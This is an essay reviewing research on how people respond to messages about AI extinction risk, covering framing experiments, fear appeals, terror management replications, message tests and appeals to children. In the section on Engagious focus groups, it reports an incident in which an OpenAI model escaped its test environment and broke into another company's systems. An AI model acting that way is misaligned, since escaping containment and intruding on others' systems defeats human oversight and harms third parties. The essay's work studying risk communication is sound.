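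The human-like wording had little or no effect on people's views about losing control of AI, jobs, safety tests, AI's overall effect on society or who is to blame for AI's harms. Hou and colleagues don't rule out a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading such wording.

They also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks. Those readers came to see AI as worse for society and lost some confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. This is surprising, because such warnings are largely about losing control. Readers may have become more negative about AI in general more than they learned a particular argument. But the survey used different statements about control before and after the reading, to avoid repetition, which made any change harder to detect.

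Framing can have more effect when it changes the claim as well as the wording. In Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues' *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including some of menacing AIs from films, made no difference by themselves, but they changed the effect of the accompanying text.

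Researchers have also tested metaphors for AI, mostly to explain dangers other than extinction. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social problems, wanted people to understand that AI can reproduce society's prejudices. It tried comparing AI to an amplifier, a telescope, steroids, a credit score and a rigged game, among others (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). In a survey experiment, the amplifier metaphor helped people see that AI isn't inherently objective. In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the institute recommends saying that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" bias.

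In focus groups and interviews, FrameWorks told people that AI is a computer program for finding patterns in data and isn't aware or conscious. This seemed to reassure some participants who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. FrameWorks counts that as a success because it considers such fears a misconception that distracts from present injustice.

This reassurance is mistaken, because Hinton and Soares's argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. If a true but largely irrelevant statement can calm people, an irrelevant statement can probably alarm them too. The evidence that people are reassured is thin, though, since it comes from six focus groups of six people each, held in August 2023.

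LawAI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies people have used for AI, and *From tools to thieves* (2025) found that people's own metaphors for AI help predict how much they trust it and how willing they are to use it. This correlation doesn't show that metaphors change trust, because people who already distrust AI may choose unflattering ones. None of these experiments tested campaigners' favorite comparisons, the chicken, the aircraft and the tiger cub, so there is little evidence on whether those change anyone's mind.

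### From a warning to an incident

In July and August 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, held *dial test* focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage.

In the July round, Engagious tested a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment and broke into another company's systems. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and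 many were horrified. This time, both conservatives and liberals found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe.

This evidence is suggestive but not experimental. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and Engagious changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, which scored much better. It also admitted that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have disarmed people who were about to say so. Participants then brought up *2001*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek* themselves. The summary doesn't report the number of participants or any scores. A better test would randomly assign people to see the executives' warning, the incident, both or neither.

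If the effect is real, it reflects quite well on the participants. A careful person might discount an executive's warning, because the executive has something to sell, and take an incident more seriously, because it shows that a model can do something its makers didn't intend. But the incident supports only part of the argument that AI could cause human extinction. It shows that companies can lose control of a model for a while, but it is much weaker evidence that a future model would have the goal of killing everyone or the ability to do it. Participants who went straight from the incident to extinction may have been relying on the availability heuristic, judging the risk by how easily an example came to mind, as homeowners do when they buy insurance after an earthquake.

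Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, which may also help explain why conservatives in YouGov's polls hadn't become more worried by 2026. However, Engagious doesn't report that liberals knew any more about it.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script claiming that AI would greatly improve health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of these claims, which might show that people can tell strong arguments from weak ones. But Engagious itself describes the script's arguments as weak, so we don't know how the warnings would have done against the best available case for optimism.

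### What happens when people get several days

Focus groups last a couple of hours. A *citizens' panel* gives randomly chosen people days to question experts and discuss a subject with each other, so it ought to show better how well the public can reason. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research that found such panels deliberate well and that elites can't easily manipulate them by how they frame an issue.

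The panel that came closest to the subject of extinction met in Britain in November 2023. Eleven people, including carers, retired engineers and tearoom owners, spent four days hearing from experts, trying AI tools and watching the government's AI Safety Summit by video link. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, say that the members were mainly fearful at first and became more hopeful as they learned. The members asked for a global body to govern AI and suggested something like an aircraft's black box to show what had happened when a model went wrong. One member, Margaret Colling, told Computer Weekly that she "would never have expected to have any cohesive opinions" on something so technical.

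Newcomers at Harvard became more worried as they learned about AI, while those in Britain became less worried. Much of the difference probably comes from what they learned. The Harvard audience heard why a future superintelligence might kill everyone, while the British panel found that ChatGPT couldn't tell them the day's weather. Knowing the limits of today's AI is useful, but it is weak evidence of what AI will be like in ten years. Soares also wanted his talk to alarm people, and the British panel's organizers, who wrote the account of it, disliked warnings that treat AI as new and mysterious. Neither group shows what people would conclude after hearing both sides at length from people with no stake in the result.

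Other exercises addressed different questions. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups. This design is much stronger than the British panel's, but the participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. In Switzerland, 40 randomly selected residents drew up 20 proposals for governing AI responsibly, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

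In a 2023 exercise, 1,000 Americans repeatedly chose between pairs of statements about making AI safe. They could also add their own statements, and participants wrote all of the top five (Citizens.is, 2023). Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) concludes that participants cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. If that holds for extinction, asking people how probable it is may be asking about the part of the problem that interests them least.

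### Telling reasoning from compliance

We can't judge whether people reasoned by how much they changed their minds. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that persuasion also works for false claims. A better test is whether people change their minds when they have good reasons to, and only then.

Researchers could adapt an experiment on conspiracy theories to test whether people change their estimates of extinction risk because of reasons or pressure. *Just the Facts* (2026) follows up earlier work in which conversations with an AI made people doubt a conspiracy theory they believed. In one version, the AI tries to persuade people without using evidence or rational argument. In another, it informs them without trying to persuade. Some people get a single message instead of a conversation, and others chat about an unrelated topic, such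 as cats and dogs. If an AI that offered no reasons raised estimates of extinction risk as much as one that did, people would be responding to pressure.

Good reasons should also change minds more than bad ones. An experiment could give some people the argument about capable machines with the wrong goals, and others a bad argument, such as that AI will hate humanity because robots do in films. The music argument was a crude version of this. Objections should be tested the same way. Kraus's suggestion that today's AI could help researchers align the next generation should lower estimates of the risk more than a remark that AI is only a computer. Varying the order of the arguments and objections would show whether people merely agree with the last thing they read.

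An incident is a particularly clear test of whether people are reasoning about the risk, because small details change what it implies about the model. People who hear that a model broke out of its test environment unprompted should worry more than people who hear that its engineers told it to try. If both groups were equally frightened, they would probably be reacting to the idea of an escape and ignoring why it happened.

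None of the studies of AI risk described here reports asking people again weeks later. An attendee who raised their estimate to please a speaker would have little reason to stick to it once home, so a lasting change would be evidence that they weren't just being polite. But people also forget good arguments and can remember bad ones for years. A follow-up would therefore have to ask people to explain their estimate as well as repeat it. Someone might still say 70% but remember only that the man at Harvard seemed very sure, and not what he argued.

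## Whether talk of extinction repels people or crowds out other concerns

Some campaigners avoid the subject of extinction because they think it puts people off. Others worry that it draws attention away from the people AI already harms. Researchers have to test the first claim by looking at how people respond to the warning itself, and the second by looking at what happens to people's other concerns.

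### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues expect extinction messages to fail, and they base this partly on *terror management theory*. According to this theory, people shield themselves from the knowledge that they will die, which would otherwise preoccupy them, by holding on to their self-esteem and their view of the world, including pride in their country. The theory predicts that when something reminds people of death, they will defend these more strongly and resist whatever threatens them. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention, but that most will then dismiss it. They suspect that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable of engaging with it".

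In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues had some Americans reflect on their own death. These people then preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did.

In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff describe an attempt to repeat this in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 people. They chose the experiment because they expected it to work, and they wanted to know whether advice from the original researchers would make it work better. A random half of the laboratories got that advice, and the others designed their own version from the published description. Neither group found the effect. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

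Klein and colleagues leave open the possibility that the mortality salience effect is real. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one of the original researchers said they wouldn't have run the study then. Researchers have also argued over which data to include, but in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, most ways of analyzing the data gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports failed replications with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, which makes the election a less convincing explanation for Klein and colleagues' result.

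Psychologists have run more than 800 studies of the idea that reminders of death shift people's values. Even that many studies can be weak evidence, because if researchers mostly publish their successes, hundreds of positive results can accumulate when the effect is tiny or doesn't exist. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests that a review of these studies by Chen and colleagues may be "the nail in the coffin" for terror management theory.

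One part of the theory has held up better. Rife (2025) reports in *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012* that 22 laboratories in 11 countries, with 3,447 participants in total, brought death-related thoughts to people's minds. A warning about extinction presumably does this too. But the replications haven't supported the theory's next claim, that thinking about death makes people defensive.

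Even if that step were sound, preferring a patriotic essayist is very different from ignoring a warning about AI. Someone who clings to their country or family when reminded of death might become more eager to protect them from a superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that terror management affects how people respond to AI.

### Fear, with and without something to do

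A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat, such as a warning about lung cancer on a cigarette packet. Research on these messages is more relevant to campaigners than research on patriotic essays, because it measures whether people accept the warning. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples, covering 27,372 people. On average, the more frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

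Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested terror management theory, because 89 of the samples involved messages that explicitly mentioned death. The theory predicts that mentioning death weakens a message that asks people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning, and strengthens one that recommends something good for self-esteem, such as dieting. It also predicts that messages about death work better after a delay, once people have stopped pushing the thought away. The data didn't support any of these predictions. Highly frightening messages also did no worse than moderately frightening ones, though only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

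Frightening messages worked better when they included an *efficacy statement*, which tells people that they can do what the message recommends or that doing it will help. In Wong and Cappella's study, a message with such a statement had a large effect on people's intentions (0.81 standard deviations), while one without it had almost none (−0.01). But Wurtele and Maddux found the largest effect (1.42) for a message with no efficacy statement, although each of their comparisons involved only 40 people.

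Some theories predict that frightening people without offering a remedy will backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for this. One of them, Dolores Albarracín, said there are "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015).

This is fairly good news for people who want to warn about extinction, but an honest efficacy statement is harder to write about AI than about smoking. A smoker can lower their own risk by quitting, whereas a person can lower their own risk of extinction only by lowering everyone's. A campaigner can truthfully say that writing to a member of Congress takes ten minutes, but will have more trouble convincing people that the letter will help. Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues had much less confidence in ordinary citizens than in governments to reduce extinction risks. A message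 might be more effective if it named a specific law and described how earlier letters had helped to pass similar ones.

Climate change poses the same problem, because one person's efforts barely affect the outcome. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 approaches to increasing public, political and financial support for climate action among 31,324 Americans. The Stanford Daily summarized the finding in its headline, *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). But a message can be positive without telling people what to do, and a frightening message can include instructions.

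Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than something they have to keep doing, such as exercising. This suggests that fear would be more useful for collecting petition signatures than for keeping volunteers in a campaign for years.

The 0.29 may not apply directly to AI, because the messages were mostly about health and safety and the average participant was under 23. Results also varied much more between studies than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular message. People already believe that cigarettes and car crashes kill, while a warning about AI has to convince them that the danger exists.

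Some researchers reject the optimistic conclusion even for health. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think that fear triggers defensive reactions and works only in very rare cases. Fear may also change what people say more than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and finds that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the articles measured behavior. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw one without the fear appeal.

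### Dire warnings about the climate

The best-known evidence that frightening messages backfire is *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper on climate change by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They thought that predictions of catastrophe threaten people's belief that the world is fair and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by denying the catastrophe.

*Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two experiments. In one, 97 Berkeley students read an article about global warming that began with the same facts for everyone but ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more skeptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly that people get what they deserve. In the other, 45 volunteers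 unscrambled sentences before watching a video of children in danger from global warming. The half whose sentences were about justice prevailing became more skeptical and less willing to change how they lived.

The explanation is plausible, and it could easily apply to AI. A world in which a few companies accidentally kill everyone is about as unjust as a world can be. But the experiments were very small. With about 48 students in each group, a simple difference between the groups had to be at least 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant:

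1.96 × √(1/48 + 1/49) ≈ 0.40

For the 45 volunteers, the figure is almost 0.6. Both figures are larger than the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. Small studies that can detect only large effects tend to overestimate the effects they do find.

Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and their coauthors called the original studies underpowered, meaning too small to be reliable, and proposed new ones with 6,860 people. Both men also contributed to a larger project, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). The team first tried to replicate three highly cited strategies and found limited evidence that these persuade people. The team then tested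 the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six messages changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, and none increased donations.

If even the best climate messages move people by only a few points, a badly chosen sentence about extinction probably won't ruin a campaign, and campaigners should be less anxious about their wording. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that Voelkel compared short messages to a session of physical therapy rather than surgery. Whether a message succeeds can also depend on the goal. *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2024) describes a 63-country experiment in which dire messages did best at getting people to share climate information.

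### A hundred million people watch a nuclear war

An important weakness of most of these experiments is that participants had to look at the message. Outside a study, someone who finds extinction unbearable to think about can avoid such messages. A frightening message could therefore persuade nearly everyone who reads it and still fail because few people choose to read it.

People had that choice, for example, on November 20, 1983, when the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched (Overpeck 2012, *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*). The prospect of seeing mass death didn't keep them away. But the film was a drama shown free on television during a tense period of the Cold War, and people who would watch it might not read a policy report on the same subject.

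The film's effect on opinions is less clear. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, describe a widespread expectation that it would turn many Americans against the arms race. On the evening of the broadcast, the researchers surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after it aired, and their subtitle calls the results "unexpected". Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, thought reports of opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's impact. They surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterward, asking how salient nuclear war was to them and whether they thought their own political actions could help prevent one.

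The two studies needn't conflict. Most viewers already knew that nuclear war would be horrific, so the film could make them think about it more without giving them a new reason to favor or oppose a particular weapon. AI is different, because many people haven't yet decided whether the danger is real. The film's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of the publicity around it, and viewers chose to watch, so they may already have differed from other people.

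Trippenbach and colleagues cite Schofield and Pavelchak's study as evidence that a film can raise an issue's salience and mobilize the public. They attribute the film's success to memories of wartime bombing. But if reminders of death repel people, those memories should have made the film harder to bear rather than more effective. Their explanation fits better with their other argument, that people ignore dangers they can't connect with their own lives. If that argument is right, the problem is that extinction from AI seems remote, and a more vivid message might solve it.

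### Eighteen messages in competition

The evidence most directly about AI comes from a message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran with 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes (jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk) to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

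They used a *MaxDiff* (maximum difference scaling) test. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18. On average, each person saw a given message a little over three times.

A small example shows how such choices become a ranking. Suppose three people each see the same four messages once:

| | Most compelling | Least compelling |
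|---|---|---|
| Ana | Jobs | Extinction |
| Ben | Children | Extinction |
| Carla | Jobs | Weapons |

A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Jobs gets 2/3, children 1/3, weapons −1/3 and extinction −2/3.

Forcing people to choose between messages helps a campaigner who has room for only one on a leaflet. If researchers instead ask people to rate messages one at a time, many will call all of them persuasive.

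In the actual test, messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest overall. The abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

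The ranking doesn't show that extinction messages repel anyone. Ana, Ben and Carla might sign a petition after reading any of the four messages, or they might not sign after reading any. They could make the same choices in both cases, which would produce the same scores. The scores also always add up to zero, because every question adds one point and takes one away. Even if all 18 messages were excellent, some would have to score below zero.

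To find out whether a message changes anything, researchers would need a survey experiment with a group that saw no message. Here are two invented sets of results from one, both of which would put jobs ahead of extinction:

| Share who sign a petition | No message | Jobs message | Extinction message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both messages help | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Extinction repels people | 10% | 11% | 7% |

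In the first case, a campaigner for a treaty on superintelligence could reasonably use the extinction message, since it works nearly as well and is about the right subject. In the second, the campaigner should drop it. The MaxDiff test can't distinguish between these cases, so Trippenbach and colleagues go too far in concluding that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action".

The test also asked people to judge what would motivate them, which they may not know. A person might pick the message about children because it seems the most respectable reason to contact a politician, without ever contacting one.

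With only three messages per theme, one weak message can also lower a whole theme's average score. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Different extinction messages might have done better, for instance one describing an AI escaping from a test environment, as happened the following summer. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that they tested only a small selection of possible messages.

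The terror management explanation has difficulty accounting for the result for weapons of mass destruction. These weapons kill on an enormous scale, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality, which threatens few people with death. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the score for the weapons messages. If so, people can respond to a deadly threat when it seems real to them, and death itself may not be what makes talk of extinction unpopular.

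They also have a professional interest in the subject. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, one for Blue State, a campaign agency, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so this interest doesn't mean they wanted the extinction messages to do badly. But they describe the test as "experimental validation" of a strategy that organizations like theirs could carry out, and every group in it was given a message. Their data are good evidence that Americans in October 2025 found messages about jobs and children more compelling than the extinction messages they were shown, but much weaker evidence that warning about extinction does harm.

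### Headlines about doom and the harms of today

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested more directly whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about nearer harms. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people on Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 British people in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

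Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction. One group's headlines were about AI as an existential threat, another's about near-term harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

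Everyone then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each one was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, people who read about existential threats should rate near-term harms lower than the control group does.

These are the differences between the two groups:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Difference | Corrected p-value |
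|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause near-term harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of near-term harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of near-term harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
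| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The correction is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the 69 effects existed, about three or four tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

Six of the seven differences for near-term harms are positive, whereas crowding out would make them negative, but only one of the six is statistically significant. Reading about existential threats may have made people slightly more worried about AI in general.

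The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about existential threats expected near-term harms to have less impact. The p-value was below 0.01 before the correction and 0.051 after it, just above the usual threshold, so the result is still some evidence of an effect. The effect is also plausible, because biased hiring software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

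But the effect didn't recur in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every outcome instead of one chosen at random. The difference was +0.11, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.45. That implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true effect in Study 3 was probably between −0.18 and +0.40. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range. Chance is a simpler explanation for the mismatch than a real effect limited to Britain, though the latter is possible because Study 2 included British people and Study 3 didn't.

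In the experiments, people who read the headlines became more willing to believe that AI could cause human extinction, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was less certain on the ten-point scale. If the headlines had made readers defensive, they should have denied that AI could do this. However, all of them had agreed to take a survey, so the experiments can't show how many people would have skipped the headlines in a newspaper.

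People considered near-term harms more likely than existential ones but rated the impact of the two about the same, which is strange if they were thinking of everybody dying. Scope insensitivity may partly explain this. The rating scale could also contribute, because someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate human extinction only one point higher.

### Where attention is scarce

Survey respondents can give two dangers high ratings, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it, and a legislative committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for wrongful arrests. *Nature*'s editors and other critics were worried about choices like these. An online survey with five headlines can't show how editors and legislators make them, or what happens after months of coverage.

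The survey's questions about near-term harms also reminded people of those harms. Someone who reads only about superintelligence for a month may hardly think about biased hiring software, but still call it a serious problem when a researcher brings it up. An open-ended question about which harms from AI worry people most would better detect this shift in attention.

Search data suggest that attention to one danger from AI can spread to another. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose a little in August 2025, when searches about AI and suicide rose much more after the news about Adam Raine. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to the larger one. This is only a correlation, and it doesn't show whether talk of extinction draws attention away from near-term harms, as the critics fear.

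Coxon's resignation in September 2026 would allow a better test, because it brought a sudden wave of coverage that had little to do with bias or fraud. Researchers could compare how often news outlets reported on near-term harms before and after the resignation, and check whether the outlets that covered extinction most heavily cut back the most. They would need to count stories as well as calculate percentages. Suppose a newspaper goes from 10 stories a month about AI, all on near-term harms, to 30, of which 12 are on near-term harms. The share falls from 100% to 40%, but the newspaper runs two more stories a month about those harms.

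A newspaper can expand its coverage of AI by cutting coverage of other subjects. A committee that deals only with technology has fewer other subjects to cut, so discussion of extinction is more likely to displace discussion of nearer harms there than in the news. The two subjects compete less if one bill can address both, as a law requiring independent audits might.

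## Appeals to children and future generations

In the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, children ranked second of six themes and extinction ranked last. The two themes differ, even though extinction would kill every child on Earth, because an appeal to children can mean at least three things. It can refer to children whom AI products harm now, such as a teenager whose chatbot encourages him to kill himself. It can refer to the listener's own children, who would die along with everyone else. Or it can refer to future generations, who would never be born if humanity ended.

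| Appeal | Who loses | What would protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Children harmed now | Some of the children who use today's products | Safer chatbots, age limits, liability |
| The listener's own children | Every child alive at the time | Preventing extinction during their lifetime |
| Future generations | People who would otherwise have existed | Preventing extinction at any date |

Only the appeal to the listener's own children is framing in the strict sense. It adds no new claim, because if AI kills everybody, it kills those children too. A message about chatbots describes a danger other than extinction, and a message about future generations adds the moral claim that it is bad if people never get to exist, which some philosophers reject.

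Whether an appeal to children applies also depends on when the disaster happens. If everyone dies in 15 years, a girl who is three today will die at 18. If the disaster happens in 150 years, she will probably have lived a full life, and only the appeal to future generations still applies.

### Baby teeth and a worried doctor

Campaigners against nuclear weapons made all three appeals. From late 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth so they could measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of bomb tests that the body stores in teeth and bones as if it were calcium. Families sent roughly 300,000 teeth. The first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed that levels had risen among children born during the 1950s. In April 1962, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*.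 It showed Benjamin Spock, the author of America's best-known book on baby care, looking down at a small girl, with the headline "Dr. Spock is worried."

President Kennedy took up this concern in July 1963. Defending a treaty to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, he spoke on television of children and grandchildren "with cancer in their bones". But the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had given both superpowers another reason to cooperate, so it is hard to tell how much the evidence from baby teeth contributed to the treaty.

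The treaty moved testing underground and reduced the fallout that had worried parents, but the arms race went on, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. The historian Paul Boyer later described the American public of those years as moving "from activism to apathy". Trippenbach and colleagues fear that a campaign about AI chatbots could stall in the same way once parents get better controls.

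The closest precedent for using a child in a message about mass death is a television advertisement for Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign. A little girl counts the petals of a daisy, then a man's voice counts down and a nuclear bomb explodes. The campaign paid to show it only once, although news programs repeated it. Johnson won by a landslide, but he was already far ahead in the polls.

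In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war that ended the species would kill everyone alive and also cause a "second death", the loss of all the generations who would have followed. The book sold very well, and that same year about a million people marched in New York for a freeze on nuclear weapons. The book didn't start the freeze campaign, which had begun in 1980, but it may have won it supporters. None of these cases had a comparison group.

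### Writing to a child, and hearing from one

Experiments on climate change provide better evidence. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group wrote a letter to a child they were close to, who would read it in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. A control group read a literary passage.

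The letter raised support for climate policies by 2.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than any of the other ten approaches. The gain was small, but average support was already about 72. The letter also worked on nearly everyone, from people who doubted climate change to people who were sure of it. That would be useful to AI campaigners, because many of their listeners doubt the danger.

Gloomy messages about the consequences of climate change raised the share of people willing to post climate information on social media by 12.1 percentage points, the largest effect in the study. But they seemed to reduce support for climate policies among people who were initially skeptical or unsure.

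Neither approach got people to make more effort. Participants could earn real trees for a charity by completing up to eight pages of a tedious search for certain combinations of digits. People who had written the letter or read the gloomy messages completed fewer pages than the control group, perhaps partly because these activities took longer than most and left them with less patience for the task.

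The letter may have worked because the writers had to describe their own efforts to protect the climate, not because it was addressed to a child. People who have just presented themselves as responsible may want their next answers to match, so a letter to an adult friend might have worked as well.

Goldwert and colleagues included the letter in their American study because it had done so well in the 63 countries. The letter made people more willing to give money to climate groups or move their savings away from banks that fund fossil fuels, and to promise to fly less and eat less beef. It did not increase political action, which covered signing a petition, writing to a representative and supporting politicians who favor climate action. This is discouraging for campaigners on AI, because people can't reduce the risk of extinction by changing their diet, and most of what campaigners ask them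 to do is political.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave some American parents an AI-written letter that appeared to come from their own child in 2050. The parents supplied the child's name, age, gender and location and chose a picture. A second group of parents got a letter from an unnamed person in 2050, and a third read a dry report. Each version described both a future in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't.

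Both letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policies or on whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The child's letter did no better than the stranger's. It changed policy support by −0.05 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.14.

The result conflicts less with the 63-country study than it seems to. A gain of 2.6 points out of 100 is equivalent to this on a scale from 1 to 7:

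0.026 × 6 ≈ 0.16

An effect of that size is just outside the interval for the child's letter but inside the interval for the stranger's letter, which ran from −0.20 to 0.18. The comparison groups also differed: parents who read the dry report learned the same climate facts as those who read a letter, while the control group in the 63 countries read literature. Powdthavee and colleagues therefore tested whether a letter has an effect beyond that of the facts, which is harder to show.

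Many parents also didn't finish reading. Powdthavee and colleagues analyzed only the 1,654 people, out of 2,422, who opened both futures. They don't report how many people began in each group, but if random assignment split the 2,422 equally, each group had about 807:

| | Opened both futures | Share of 807 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 659 | 82% |
| Letter from a stranger | 515 | 64% |
| Letter from own child | 480 | 59% |

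Roughly four in ten parents who were due to hear from their own child may have given up partway. Some may have found the letter upsetting or creepy, and others may have lost patience with the extra steps. Leaving them out makes the comparison less fair, because the parents who finished were probably more interested. That should have made the letters look more effective than they were, but they still showed no effect on policy support.

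The letters may also have discouraged parents. On a seven-point scale, parents who read the child's letter rated the better future 0.30 points less likely than parents who read the report did, and the difference was 0.42 points for the stranger's letter. Powdthavee and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. One possible explanation is that a story that makes a good future vivid also makes it harder to believe.

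### How you will be remembered

People can also care about the future because they want future generations to think well of them. In *How Will I Be Remembered*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) asked some of 312 Americans to write a short essay on what they wanted to be remembered for by future generations. The rest wrote nothing. Everyone then said how much of a $10 lottery prize they would give to an environmental charity if they won.

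Those who wrote the essay promised $3.34 on average, and the others $2.31. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference was probably between $0.36 and $1.70. Essay writers also believed slightly more strongly in climate change and the need to act on it, and said they would do more about it over the next month. The effect on gifts to an environmental group is striking because the essay instructions were about having a positive impact in general, for example by teaching skills to others.

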